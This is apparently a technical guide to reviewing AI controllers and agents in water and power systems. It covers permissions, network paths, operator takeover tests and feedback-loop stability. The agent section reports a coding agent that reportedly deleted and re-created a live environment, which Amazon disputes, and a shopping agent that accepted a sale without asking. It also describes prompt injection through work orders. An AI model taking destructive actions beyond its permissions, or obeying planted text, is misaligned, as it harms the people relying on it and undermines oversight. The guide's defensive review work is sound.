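For the interlock, the team traces the float, the wire, the relay that cuts the power, and any way to bypass the float switch. Suppose maintenance staff can bypass the switch from the supervisory system to test the pumps. The AI server is on the same network, so a fault or an intruder on that server could disable the only protection against an overflow. A key switch on the relay cabinet would still let staff bypass the float switch for tests, but would keep the interlock separate from the network. The team then disconnects the AI server and the gateway, lifts the float by hand, and confirms that the pumps stop.

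### Agents with permission to act

Agents based on language models need further checks, because an agent can combine its tools in ways that nobody listed. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, argues that putting AI agents on call to repair computer systems amounts to automating a control system, since operations work consists of actions that keep a system healthy. On that view, an agent that is allowed to restart the town's gateway belongs on the map as a controller, even if it never operates a pump.

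The clearest recent case involves an online service rather than a physical plant. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud business use to track their spending, had an outage in one region. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* relays the Financial Times' claim that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had decided to "delete and re-create the environment". The Decoder, also citing the newspaper, reports that the outage lasted 13 hours and quotes a senior employee who said engineers had let the agent work without intervention.

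Amazon rejects this account and attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the same could have happened with any developer tool or with manual action. It calls the event extremely limited and says it received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

Amazon and some of its employees disagree more about blame than about permissions. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports employees as saying that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers involved didn't need a second person's approval. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon is right that a person could have made the same change. But an engineer may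 know not to use a dangerous permission they have held for years, while an agent with the same permission may not know this. Whoever was to blame, a list of what the agent could actually do would have exposed the problem beforehand.

Thapa and colleagues recommend what they call bounded deployment, which includes narrow permissions, a checked route to each tool, human approval and a way to undo changes. In the town, the agent might have an account that can read alarms and draft a setpoint, but can't change modes, delete anything or approve its own drafts. The agent should have its own account, because CISA wants logs to distinguish the AI from ordinary users, and they can't if it uses the operator's login. The team then logs in as the agent and tries each forbidden action on a test system, which should refuse every one.

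Approvals should expire. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* describes a man whose shopping agent accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard. He expected it to ask him first, but he had earlier set its permission to "Always".

A language model that reads alarm messages, work orders and manuals may treat any sentence in them as an instruction. A range check can reject an absurd number sent to a conventional controller, but it can't catch a misleading sentence. An attacker can exploit this by planting text (prompt injection), but ordinary text can also mislead the model. Suppose a technician writes "ignore the low-level alarm, sensor being replaced" in a work order and never closes it. A month later, the model reads the order and dismisses a real alarm. The team should list every source of text the model reads, find out who can write to each, and remove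 closed or outdated entries. It should also assume that some bad text will get through, and set the model's permissions so that they are safe even if the model follows it.

The agent's output can also vary. The team gives it the same alarm 100 times. If it recommends restarting pump 2 in 97 runs and pump 1 in the other three, it looks reliable, but at ten such alarms a day it would pick the wrong pump about twice a week. The agent should therefore choose from a short list of permitted commands, and an ordinary program should check each choice against the state of the plant. If pump 2 has reported the fault, the program rejects a command to restart pump 1.

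### New paths into the control network

CISA prefers that a plant push data out to an AI system, or pass it through an intermediary, without giving the AI persistent access to the plant's network. It advises against leaving a path open for the AI or its vendor to log in and fetch the data, though that is the easiest way to supply it. For data that goes to the business network, CISA recommends one-way transfers and a staging area that keeps an audit record. This arrangement preserves the existing separation between the plant's networks and means that someone who breaks into the AI system has no standing route to the pumps.

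One permitted connection can give access to many devices. In a lab test by the consultancy Booz Allen, a single supervisory gateway already held live sessions to 14 control devices, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026).

Sending data one way has few drawbacks for a maintenance forecast. It is harder with an AI controller, because the controller's commands have to get back into the control network. The town could run the controller on a server inside that network and install updates from files that an engineer has checked. The controller would then need its own hardware and someone able to maintain it, and the vendor couldn't log in remotely to fix a fault.

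Alternatively, the AI controller could stay outside the control network. Every 15 minutes, a small program inside the network opens a connection to the staging area, collects one setpoint, which must be between 0 and 1,000, and closes the connection. Nobody outside the network can open a connection into it. A setpoint of zero still passes the range check and can use up the fire reserve, so the local controller needs its own limit on how far the tank's level may fall.

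This arrangement also costs time. Suppose the staging area makes each reading 20 minutes old when the AI controller uses it, and the setpoint then applies for 15 minutes. At peak demand with the pumps off, the tank can lose water for 35 minutes after the reading. To protect the fire reserve, the AI controller must stop drawing the tank down at

900 + 800 × 35/60 ≈ 1,370 m³

instead of 1,200. The town gives up about 170 m³ of storage that it could have used to avoid expensive electricity. Delay can also make a control loop unstable, which needs a separate check. If the plant pushes readings out every minute, it gets most of the storage back.

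The drawings show only the planned paths, so the team should record the network traffic for a week that includes a software update and compare it with the firewall rules. The team may find a remote login that the vendor used during installation and nobody closed. If the vendor needs access, CISA advises routing it through the plant's existing guarded entry point.

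## Checking whether operators can understand the system and take over

Several remedies so far end with an alert to the operator, which helps only if the operator can work out what has gone wrong and run the pumps by hand before the tank reaches its fire reserve. A plant can lose this ability in four ways. The review team tests for each separately because an operator may do well on one test and badly on another.

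| What the plant loses | In the example network | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the process | The operator believes the tank holds 2,400 m³ when it holds 900 | Pause a simulation and ask for the current state |
| Knowledge of the AI | The operator can't tell whether the pumps are off to save money or because something has failed | Ask for the AI controller's next command and the reason for it |
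| Independent judgement | The operator approves 300 m³ an hour because the AI recommended it | Insert wrong recommendations and count how many the operator accepts |
| Manual skill | The operator takes over and sets the flow too high, then too low | Switch off the AI without warning and time the recovery |

### How operators lose touch

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained most of this long before machine learning was used in control rooms. The paper covers conventional automation in process plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator with the rest, which usually meant watching the automation and taking over when it failed.

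Operators have trouble monitoring a display where little happens. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on such a display for more than about half an hour, and an operator's shift lasts about eight hours. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

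An operator who has only been watching also lacks a feel for the process. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic controller doesn't have time to do this.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this effect. Their participants did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. How much control participants had depended on the condition. When the expert system failed, participants who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the task to passively receiving results. This explanation doesn't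 depend on the task or on how the program was built, so it could also apply to a waterworks, even though running one is very different from a navigation task.

Operators lose track of the AI for a different reason. A controller that corrects disturbances well can hide a fault until it has no more room to correct. Suppose a leak of 200 m³ an hour opens in the town's main. The AI controller raises the flow, and the tank level looks normal all day. At peak demand the town uses 800 m³ an hour, so the pumps have to deliver 1,000, which is their maximum. If the leak then grows to 300, the tank starts to lose 100 m³ an hour, and the operator first sees a problem when the pumps are already at full capacity.

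An AI controller can also make operators' experience misleading. For ten years, the pumps stopped at suppertime only when there was a fault. Now the controller usually stops them because electricity is expensive then, so operators have less reason to investigate.

Approving advice without checking it is known as automation bias. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic et al., 2024) describes how grid operators make decisions, using a model from research on firefighters. Experienced operators recognise a pattern, think of one course of action, run through it mentally, and take it if it seems to work. They consider a second option only if the first one fails. An AI recommendation could easily take the place of that first option, so that operators check whether the AI's idea is plausible and never come up with another. The paper didn't test this,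 but the acceptance test described below can.

Relying too little on the computer can also hurt performance. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

Operators lose manual skill when they don't use it. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. After a few years of watching an automated system, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. The operator also has trouble telling whether an odd response comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

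There is some recent evidence from medicine on how quickly people can lose skills after they start working with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

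The evidence from these doctors applies only partly to a control room. The doctors were spotting shapes on a screen, which they did every working day, and nobody asked them to rescue a failing process. But they still did some examinations unaided, while the town's operators might not run the pumps by hand for a year.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio left 50 million people in eight US states and Canada without electricity. It involved conventional software and no AI. The alarm program in the control room of the Ohio utility FirstEnergy stopped working at about 14:14, according to BTW Media's summary of the official chronology. Nothing on the operators' screens made this obvious. At 15:05 a high-voltage line touched a tree and went out of service, and about an hour later the failure became unstoppable.

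By then FirstEnergy had lost three high-voltage lines without its operators knowing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The operators took no action that might have contained the problem. The final investigation concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area, the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports.

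The operators did have other signs of trouble. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* reports that one of them was worried about low voltages as early as 13:13 and asked for support. But dispatchers said the low voltages were in line with what they had seen before. No alarm indicated otherwise, and FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted a failed server that afternoon, didn't check with the operators whether the alarms were working.

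The Task Force put FirstEnergy's inadequate awareness of the situation in its first group of causes. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. Both findings differ from the popular account, in which a software bug blacked out the Northeast. NERC has a point, because alarm software will fail from time to time and a company can plan for that. The alarm failure still matters to a reviewer, though, because the operators' whole picture depended on that connection, and they had no way to tell whether silence meant that the grid was fine or that the alarm had failed.

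The town can make that distinction cheaply. Its alarm system could send a test signal every ten minutes, with a light in the control room that goes out when a signal fails to arrive. Bainbridge called such checks "alarms on alarms". It also helps to leave time to repair tools that fail. North American grid operators must assess the reliability of their network every 30 minutes, but Anderson and colleagues report that in practice they do so every five minutes, which leaves them time to repair a failed program before the deadline.

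### Interviewing operators

The reviewer interviews operators before the tests to learn what to test. The reviewer talks to them one at a time, without their manager, and includes someone from the night shift.

Engineers and operators often think about the same equipment differently. Anderson and colleagues report that US grid operators mostly come from field crews or naval power plants, and know each piece of equipment by its sound, its temperature or the resistance of its crank handle. Engineers tend to treat all equipment with the same rating as identical. An engineer on the review team may therefore not think to ask about cues that operators use every day.

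The best questions are about particular events:

- What was the last odd evening you had? What did you notice first, and what did you think was happening?
- If the pumps stop at six in the evening, what could the reasons be, and how would you tell them apart?
- How would you find out that the level reading was wrong?
- If you change the flow by hand, what will the AI controller do next, and when?

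The reviewer compares the answers with the control structure. If four of the six operators say that a manual setting stays in force until they release it, the team has found the weakness behind the ten-minute override without running a test. The reviewer also lists the cues and rules of thumb the operators mention and asks which will still work once the AI is in control. If operators used to recognize a worn pump by its noise when they started it by hand, the plant needs another way to detect wear.

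### Pausing a simulation

The team then sits an operator in front of a simulation of the plant. The reviewer pauses the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the screens and asks a few questions. How much water is in the tank, and is the level rising or falling? How much are the pumps delivering, and who or what set that flow? What will the AI controller do next, and why? When will the level reach the fire reserve if nothing changes?

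The questions follow the stages by which, according to Anderson and colleagues, operators come to understand a situation: perceiving the readings, understanding what they mean, and then anticipating what will happen. Operators often do well on the readings and badly on the rest, so the team should score the questions for each stage separately. Suppose the six operators each answer the questions at four pauses. They give the displayed volume correctly in 22 of 24 answers, but correctly predict whether the next setpoint will be higher, lower or the same in only nine. That is 38%, hardly better than the 33% they would get by guessing, so they know the state of the tank but have almost no idea what the AI is doing.

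Some pauses should come during a fault. At 17:30 in the frozen-sensor example, the screen shows 2,100 m³ but the tank holds 1,700. A good answer would be that the reading can't be right, because it hasn't changed in half an hour even though the pumps have been off. Operators couldn't be expected to know the true figure.

If operators can't predict the AI controller, the screen could show its planned flow for the next two hours and the price and demand the plan depends on. An operator would then notice if the controller departed from the plan. Bainbridge goes further, arguing that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient. For the town, this might mean a simpler controller that changes the flow four times a day. It would save less on electricity, but each operator could predict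 its next change.

### Inserting wrong recommendations

The third test measures how often operators accept bad advice. If the AI controller has direct control, the team instead counts how often operators override a bad setpoint in time.

Some wrong recommendations should be detectable from the screen alone, such as stopping the pumps when the tank holds 1,000 m³. Others should agree with everything on the screen and conflict only with an independent source, such as the pressure gauge at the foot of the tank. Suppose each of the six operators sees 50 recommendations, five of which are wrong.

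| Recommendation | Number shown | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the screen shows it | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Wrong, but only the gauge shows it | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| Correct | 270 | 243 | 90% |

Overall, the operators accepted half of the wrong recommendations. More importantly, they are fairly good at catching nonsense but rarely look at the gauge. Moving the gauge's reading next to the "approve" button may help more than another training course. The last row also matters because operators who reject everything would catch every error but make the AI useless.

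An approval step that lets half the dangerous setpoints through doesn't protect the town for long. If the controller proposes 96 setpoints a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, a dangerous one arrives about every ten days, and the operator approves one about every three weeks.

The real figure is probably worse than the test suggests. In the test, one recommendation in ten is wrong, so operators soon expect errors and look for them. Bainbridge observes that people don't monitor automation effectively after it has worked acceptably for a long time. The team can make the test more realistic by hiding two or three errors in a long series of correct recommendations, though this takes more sessions. It shouldn't insert errors into the live system, because that is dangerous and because, as Bainbridge warns, operators who meet artificial failures will stop trusting the computer.

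A trust questionnaire can't replace measurements of how operators perform with a system. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US point out in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* that a questionnaire records how reliable a system seems, which may differ from how reliable it is. They use one alongside other measures in a method designed for a neural network that recommends what to do if a piece of grid equipment fails. The method records how long the operator takes, how many changes the operator makes to the grid, and how far the grid is outside its limits afterwards. The operator also wears a chest strap that measures variation in the time between heartbeats, which falls as mental workload rises.

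Their paper describes a trial with a single pilot participant, so it offers a way to test an AI assistant but can't show whether such assistants help. The measures are still useful for a water network, because an operator who follows good advice but takes twice as long to act on it, under mental strain, may have no attention left for a phone call about a fire.

### Switching off the AI

In the last test, the AI controller stops without warning while an operator is running a simulated evening shift. The operators know that a failure will come sometime in the next month, but not when or what kind. As on a real shift, one person should be on duty and the phone should ring.

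The reviewer records when the operator first says that something is wrong, when the operator names the right cause, and when the process is back under control, because a single total would not show which part to improve. The reviewer also records how many times the operator changes the flow. If two operators both recover in 40 minutes, one with three changes and the other with 14, the second has probably lost some manual skill and could damage the main.

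The team should include a run in which the forecasts slowly get worse, not only runs in which the system stops completely, and see whether anyone notices. Bainbridge argues that automatic systems should fail obviously, since a gradual decline is hard to notice. CISA wants AI systems to fail gracefully, without disrupting critical operations. A system can do both if the process degrades gradually but the alarm is obvious.

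Six successes say less than they seem to. A crew that failed in 39% of such emergencies would still pass six exercises in a row about one time in 20:

0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05

The team should run several different exercises with each operator and take the slowest recovery seriously, even if the average is acceptable. It should also separately assess operators hired after the AI was installed. Bainbridge was concerned in 1983 that automated plants were relying on former manual operators whose skills the next generation would not have.

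Practice is the main remedy. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or on a simulator if that isn't possible. One hour in each of three daily shifts would switch the AI off for an eighth of the time. One hour a week for each of the six operators would switch it off for under 4% of the time, and the town could schedule those hours for when electricity isn't at its most expensive. Operators would still need a simulator to practice for faults that nobody wants to cause on purpose. That practice should include faults they haven't seen, because following a written procedure doesn't prepare them for faults it leaves out.

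Leaving some of the routine work with the operator may also help. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people ran a simulated control task in which the computer did varying amounts of the work and sometimes failed. Participants recovered less well from the failures if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. Having operators type in recommended setpoints may therefore keep them readier to take over, although it does nothing to expose a stale reading.

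### The time budget

Operators have to be able to take over in less time than the process allows. In the frozen-sensor example, the tank takes 90 minutes to fall from 2,100 m³ to the fire reserve. We assume for now that the system does not switch to the fallback controller automatically, so the operator is the only safeguard. All the operator times here are also assumed, and the town would replace them with times from its own exercises.

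| | Notice | Diagnose | Act | Total | Water left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm on the reading | 45 min | 30 min | 20 min | 95 min | 833 m³ |
| Alarm when the reading doesn't match the flow | 15 min | 30 min | 20 min | 65 min | 1,233 m³ |

Without the alarm, the operator is five minutes too late, and the tank is 67 m³ into the fire reserve. The alarm leaves 25 minutes to spare, entirely because the operator notices sooner; everything else takes the operator just as long.

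Forty-five minutes may be optimistic. If operators rely on checking the pressure gauge every two hours, they could take two hours just to notice a fault. Half an hour for diagnosis is more plausible because it matches the longest time Bainbridge's operators spent getting a feel for the plant, though they weren't dealing with a fault.

The budget looks much worse from the AI controller's lower limit of 1,200 m³, where the reserve is only 22 minutes away. For a takeover time of 65 minutes to be short enough at peak demand, the tank would have to hold at least

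900 + 800 × 65/60 ≈ 1,770 m³

when the fault begins. The company could forbid the AI controller to go below that level, but it would give up about 570 m³ of the storage that makes the controller worth having.

Operators can save some time by acting before they diagnose the problem. Bainbridge suggests gaining time with responses that people have practised until they are automatic. An operator who hears the alarm could confirm that no repair crew has closed a main, set the pumps to full flow, and diagnose afterwards. That takes 15 + 20 = 35 minutes, and the tank then needs to hold about 1,370 m³, which is much less than before but still more than it can hold.

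At 1,200 m³, no realistic operator can protect the fire reserve, so the automatic handover to the fallback controller has to do it. The operator instead has to prevent an overflow, because the fallback controller uses the same jammed sensor. The alarm sounds at the handover, and the operator then needs 50 minutes to diagnose the problem and act. Even at night-time demand the tank takes about 82 minutes to fill, so the operator can do this in time.

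Operators of other networks have much less time. Anderson and colleagues report that North American grid operators have 15 minutes to correct a violation that could spread across the network. An operator who needs 15 minutes to understand the situation has no time left to correct it. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge says that only a reliable automatic response is adequate, and that the plant should not be built if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

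### Whether human approval is a safeguard

CISA and its partner agencies recommend keeping people in decisions about critical operations. They argue that operators know the context, can catch the AI's errors, and stay in practice for an emergency by taking part. Researchers who want to bring language models into control rooms mostly agree. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) calls human oversight crucial.

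Bainbridge objects that the task may be impossible. If a company installs a computer because it takes more into account than a person can, the operator can't check its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable. Approval can then become a formality, with a person pressing a button 96 times a day. CISA's guidance acknowledges parts of this problem, warning that people may rely on AI too much and miss whatever it misses, and that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias.

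Each side is right about different hazards. In the fire scenarios, only the operator knew about the fire, so an operator who had to approve each setpoint would probably have refused to cut the flow. Requiring approval would not have helped with the frozen gateway or the local controller left in maintenance mode, because the operator would have had no reason to refuse.

The team can therefore check, for each loss scenario, whether the person approving would have information the AI lacks and enough time to use it. If so, the team can count approval as a safeguard, using the success rate it measured when it tested operators on wrong recommendations. Otherwise, the plant needs a fixed limit, a separate sensor or an interlock. This review takes an afternoon and avoids a general argument about whether people should be in the loop.

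Explanations of the AI's reasoning are a popular way to make approval more meaningful. CISA encourages operators to ask for them, but says it is an open question whether current techniques are adequate for OT. The research that Wenskovitch and colleagues review links transparency with greater trust in automation, which is different from catching more errors. On the evening the gateway froze, the AI controller could have explained that it chose 300 m³ an hour because the tank held 2,400 and electricity was expensive. This explanation would have made a dangerous command more convincing, even though it described the controller's decision accurately.

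An explanation is more useful if it helps the operator check the facts behind the decision. For example, if the screen shows "Level 2,400 m³, measured at 17:00" at 18:30, the operator can see at once that the reading is 90 minutes old. The team can test a proposed explanation by adding it to the display, repeating the exercise with wrong recommendations, and comparing the results. The explanation is worth including if operators accept fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting many more correct ones.

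A company should also decide beforehand how responsible operators are for the actions they approve. If an operator approves a setpoint that drains a tank, the log will record that approval. But the company has no grounds for blaming the operator if its own tests found that operators could not detect such an error.

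## Checking for feedback loops

Most of the faults described so far run in one direction, from a wrong or late reading to a bad command to a low tank. But the AI controller's next reading is the tank's level, so each command also affects the reading that follows it. A small error can shrink or grow as it goes around this loop.

Feedback is stabilising if it counteracts a change. For example, when a tank is too full, the AI controller reduces the inflow and the level falls. Feedback is amplifying if it reinforces a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Engineers call stabilising feedback "negative" and amplifying feedback "positive", but these terms don't mean bad and good.

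To tell stabilising loops from amplifying ones on paper, the reviewer marks each arrow with a plus if a rise in the first quantity raises the second, and with a minus if it lowers the second. The loop is stabilising if the number of minuses is odd, and amplifying if it is even or zero. The tank's loop is stabilising because it has one minus, from volume to setpoint, where a higher volume lowers the setpoint. The other arrows are pluses, since a higher setpoint increases the flow and more flow raises the volume.

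A loop with the right sign can still go wrong if its corrections arrive late.

### A correction that arrives too late

Suppose the AI controller has to hold the tank at 2,000 m³. Each setpoint is the expected demand plus or minus a correction, which is sized to remove a fraction g (the gain) of the tank's deviation within the next 15 minutes. If the tank is 100 m³ too full and g is 0.8, the correction is sized to remove 80 m³, so the controller sets the pumps 320 m³ an hour below expected demand.

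If the reading is n steps old, the deviation e changes from one step to the next like this:

e(k+1) = e(k) − g·e(k−n)

Here k counts 15-minute steps. The table shows what happens with g = 0.8 when the tank has been 100 m³ too full for a while.

| Minutes | Fresh reading (n = 0) | 15 minutes old (n = 1) | 30 minutes old (n = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 4 | −60 | −60 |
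| 45 | 1 | −76 | −140 |
| 60 | 0 | −28 | −156 |
| 75 | 0 | 33 | −108 |
| 90 | 0 | 55 | 4 |
| 105 | 0 | 29 | 129 |
| 120 | 0 | −15 | 215 |

The last column shows what would happen with the gateway that has the queue. After half an hour the tank is already 60 m³ too low, but the controller is still using a reading of 100 m³ too much, so it takes off another 80 m³. By the time the reading shows the shortage, the controller has made it worse, and it then overcorrects in the other direction. The swings die away if the reading is one step old.

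The loop settles only if

0 < g < 2·cos(nπ/(2n+1))

The upper limit is 2 for a fresh reading, 1 for a reading one step old, 0.618 for two steps and 0.445 for three. The formula comes from the case where the gain is exactly at the limit and the tank oscillates with constant amplitude. In that case, e(k) = cos(ωk) for some ω. This satisfies the equation only if ω = π/(2n+1) and g = 2·sin(ω/2), which equals the limit above.

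One full swing takes 2π/ω, or 2(2n+1), steps. For n = 2, that is ten steps, or two and a half hours. If old records show that a tank rose and fell every two and a half hours, an engineer has a reason to look for a half-hour delay.

The staging area that kept the AI controller outside the control network made the controller's readings 20 minutes old. That delay is longer than one step, so the team should round it up to two. The staging area was added for security, but it also cut the highest safe gain from 2 to about 0.6.

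### What the calculation leaves out

The equation assumes that the pumps can always deliver the correction. At average demand they can add or remove at most 125 m³ in 15 minutes, so the swings in the last column stop growing at about 240 m³ either side of the target. Swings of that size wouldn't draw on the fire reserve. But the pumps would go from off to full speed and back every two and a half hours, which wears out motors and can send pressure waves along the main.

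A learned controller also has no single value of g, so the team has to measure g at a given point by changing the reading slightly and noting how the setpoint changes. Suppose a reading of 2,000 m³ produces a setpoint of 500 m³ an hour and a reading of 1,950 m³ produces 620 m³ an hour, with everything else the same. The extra 120 m³ an hour adds 30 m³ in a quarter of an hour. Dividing that by the 50 m³ change in the reading gives a g of 0.6 at that point.

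The same controller may react much more sharply elsewhere. Around its 1,200 m³ limit, a reading of 1,210 might produce an output of 300, and a reading of 1,190 an output of 1,000. A change of 20 m³ then adds 175 m³ per step, so g is 8.75, more than four times the limit for a fresh reading. Even so, at peak demand the tank would only move up and down between about 1,075 and 1,250 m³. But with readings half an hour old, the same rule would let it fall to about 825 m³, which is inside the fire reserve.

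The team can therefore use the formula to decide where to look, and a simulation with real pump limits to see how much the swings matter. Both should use the longest delay the team measured, because longer delays on busy days can make an otherwise stable loop unstable.

### Two controllers on one tank

Suppose the town adds a well with its own pump. A second vendor supplies the well's AI controller, which monitors the same tank. Each controller has a gain of 0.4 and uses readings that are half an hour old.

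Each vendor tests its controller with the other one switched off. The deviation goes 100, 60, 20, −20, −44, −52, −44, −26, −6, and dies away because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.618, so both controllers pass. When both run, each removes 0.4 of the same earlier deviation. Together they remove 0.8, and the tank's deviation follows the growing column in the table. The vendors made no mistakes, but they could not have found this problem by testing separately.

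Controllers can also work against each other without causing swings. Suppose the readings are now fresh, but the AI controller has a target of 2,000 m³ and the well's controller has a target of 2,200. The tank settles at 2,100, with the AI controller running its pumps 160 m³ an hour lower than it otherwise would and the well's controller running its pump 160 higher. The operator's screen shows a steady level while the town overuses its well. A reviewer should therefore check the controllers' commands as well as the tank level.

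If two controllers acting on the same tank are both learned, each one's training data reflects how the other behaved at the time. When one vendor retrains its controller to react faster, the tank no longer responds as it did in the other controller's training data, even though the other controller hasn't changed. A new version of either controller is therefore a reason to test both again.

There is little direct evidence about how AI controllers interact in real plants. Thapa and colleagues suggest that AI systems protecting neighbouring equipment could reinforce a disturbance instead of damping it, but they report no experiment. They linked only 23 of the 226 sources in their survey to failures that spread between systems, and they call this evidence sparse, so it can't show how common the problem is. But the arithmetic of feedback loops doesn't depend on how the controllers were built,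 so a shortage of AI cases is no reason to skip the check.

### Many devices and one signal

The gains of thousands of small devices, such as electric cars, add up just as those of two large devices do. Smart charging moves charging to hours when demand is low or electricity is cheap, which a timer can do without AI.

Suppose 100,000 electric cars are plugged in and set to start charging at 22:00, and each draws 7 kW. Demand jumps by 700 MW within moments. If the price follows demand, it then rises, the cars stop charging, the price falls, and they all start again.

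British rules spread this jump out over time. According to the Department for Transport's *Electric Vehicle Smart Charging* (2021), the government was concerned about large numbers of charge points switching at once, including when power returns after a cut. The UK Government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require each charge point to wait for a random time, up to 600 seconds by default, before charging starts or its rate changes, so the 700 MW arrives at about 70 MW a minute. Charge points must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, which would reduce the rate to about 23 MW a minute, and must allow the maximum delay to be changed remotely.

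The delay gives power stations time to respond, but demand still ends up 700 MW higher. A local transformer that can't carry the load will still overheat, only ten minutes later. Owners can also cancel the delay, and it doesn't apply while the charge point is providing grid balancing services that need a quick response. A reviewer should work out how many devices could skip the delay at the same moment. The Department for Transport wrote that requirements on devices can't fully deal with grid stability, and that the default delay may have to get longer as the number of electric cars grows.

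The government also had to avoid creating a new peak with its own default setting. Many respondents to its consultation warned that a fixed off-peak period could do this. The government therefore specified only the hours to avoid, 8:00 to 11:00 and 16:00 to 22:00 on weekdays, and hoped that sellers would choose different hours for charging, although 22:00 is still an obvious time to start.

Learned schedulers could settle on the same time even without a shared timer. If one vendor supplies thousands of homes with the same model and the same price forecast, the model may schedule them all for the same 15 minutes. The team should ask the vendor how many copies run nearby and what signals they share.

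### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, many power plants in Spain responded in the same way to a change in the grid's voltage, and each response made the change larger. The result was a blackout across continental Spain and Portugal. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, describes several interacting causes, all involving conventional equipment and the rules for running it, not AI.

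The voltage on an alternating-current grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A heavily loaded power line absorbs more reactive power than it produces, while a lightly loaded one produces more than it absorbs (Bialek, 2026, *Iberian blackout*).

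In Spain, wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they generated, whatever the voltage. When a plant disconnected because the voltage was too high, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the lines that had carried its electricity became more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage further, which caused other plants to disconnect. An increase in either the voltage or the number of connected plants reduced the other, so the loop had two negative links and was amplifying.

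Operators had unintentionally brought the grid closer to this point. Twice in the half hour before the blackout, power on the grid began to swing back and forth. The operators responded by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, which reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage, although it stayed within the permitted range. They had also switched off some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage dipped during the swings. The voltage then rose quickly, and the large disconnections began.

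| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Spain has lost all its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco |

The second large loss came 19 seconds after the first, and the third came one second after that.

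An automatic safeguard then made the failure worse. When a grid loses generation, its frequency falls, and the safeguard disconnects customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. This loop stabilises frequency, but customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, so disconnecting it raised the voltage and caused more plants to drop out, as Bialek describes. A team that had checked the safeguard only against falling frequency would have approved it.

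Connecting more shunt reactors could have stabilised the voltage, but operators in Spain switch them by hand. ENTSO-E found that only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. The grid separated from its neighbours 24 seconds after the first large loss, which left no time to connect the rest.

This was only partly a structural vulnerability, because some parts did not work as specified. Some conventional power stations gave less voltage support than the rules required, and protection at some plants disconnected them too early. But Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports the panel's view that no factor would have caused the collapse alone, and Spanish rules called for the fixed proportion that drove the loop.

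Experts disagree about how well the operators dealt with the swings. ENTSO-E says their measures worked. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) estimates that there was almost no damping during the swings, and says the measures treated symptoms. Iberdrola and Endesa, which run power plants in Spain, paid for EPRI's review, and it draws on the panel's earlier factual report, not the final one. Both accounts link the operators' actions to the changes in voltage, and that link is what matters for finding the loop. EPRI also counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, and warns that rapid switching can outpace software that reassesses the grid only every five or ten minutes.

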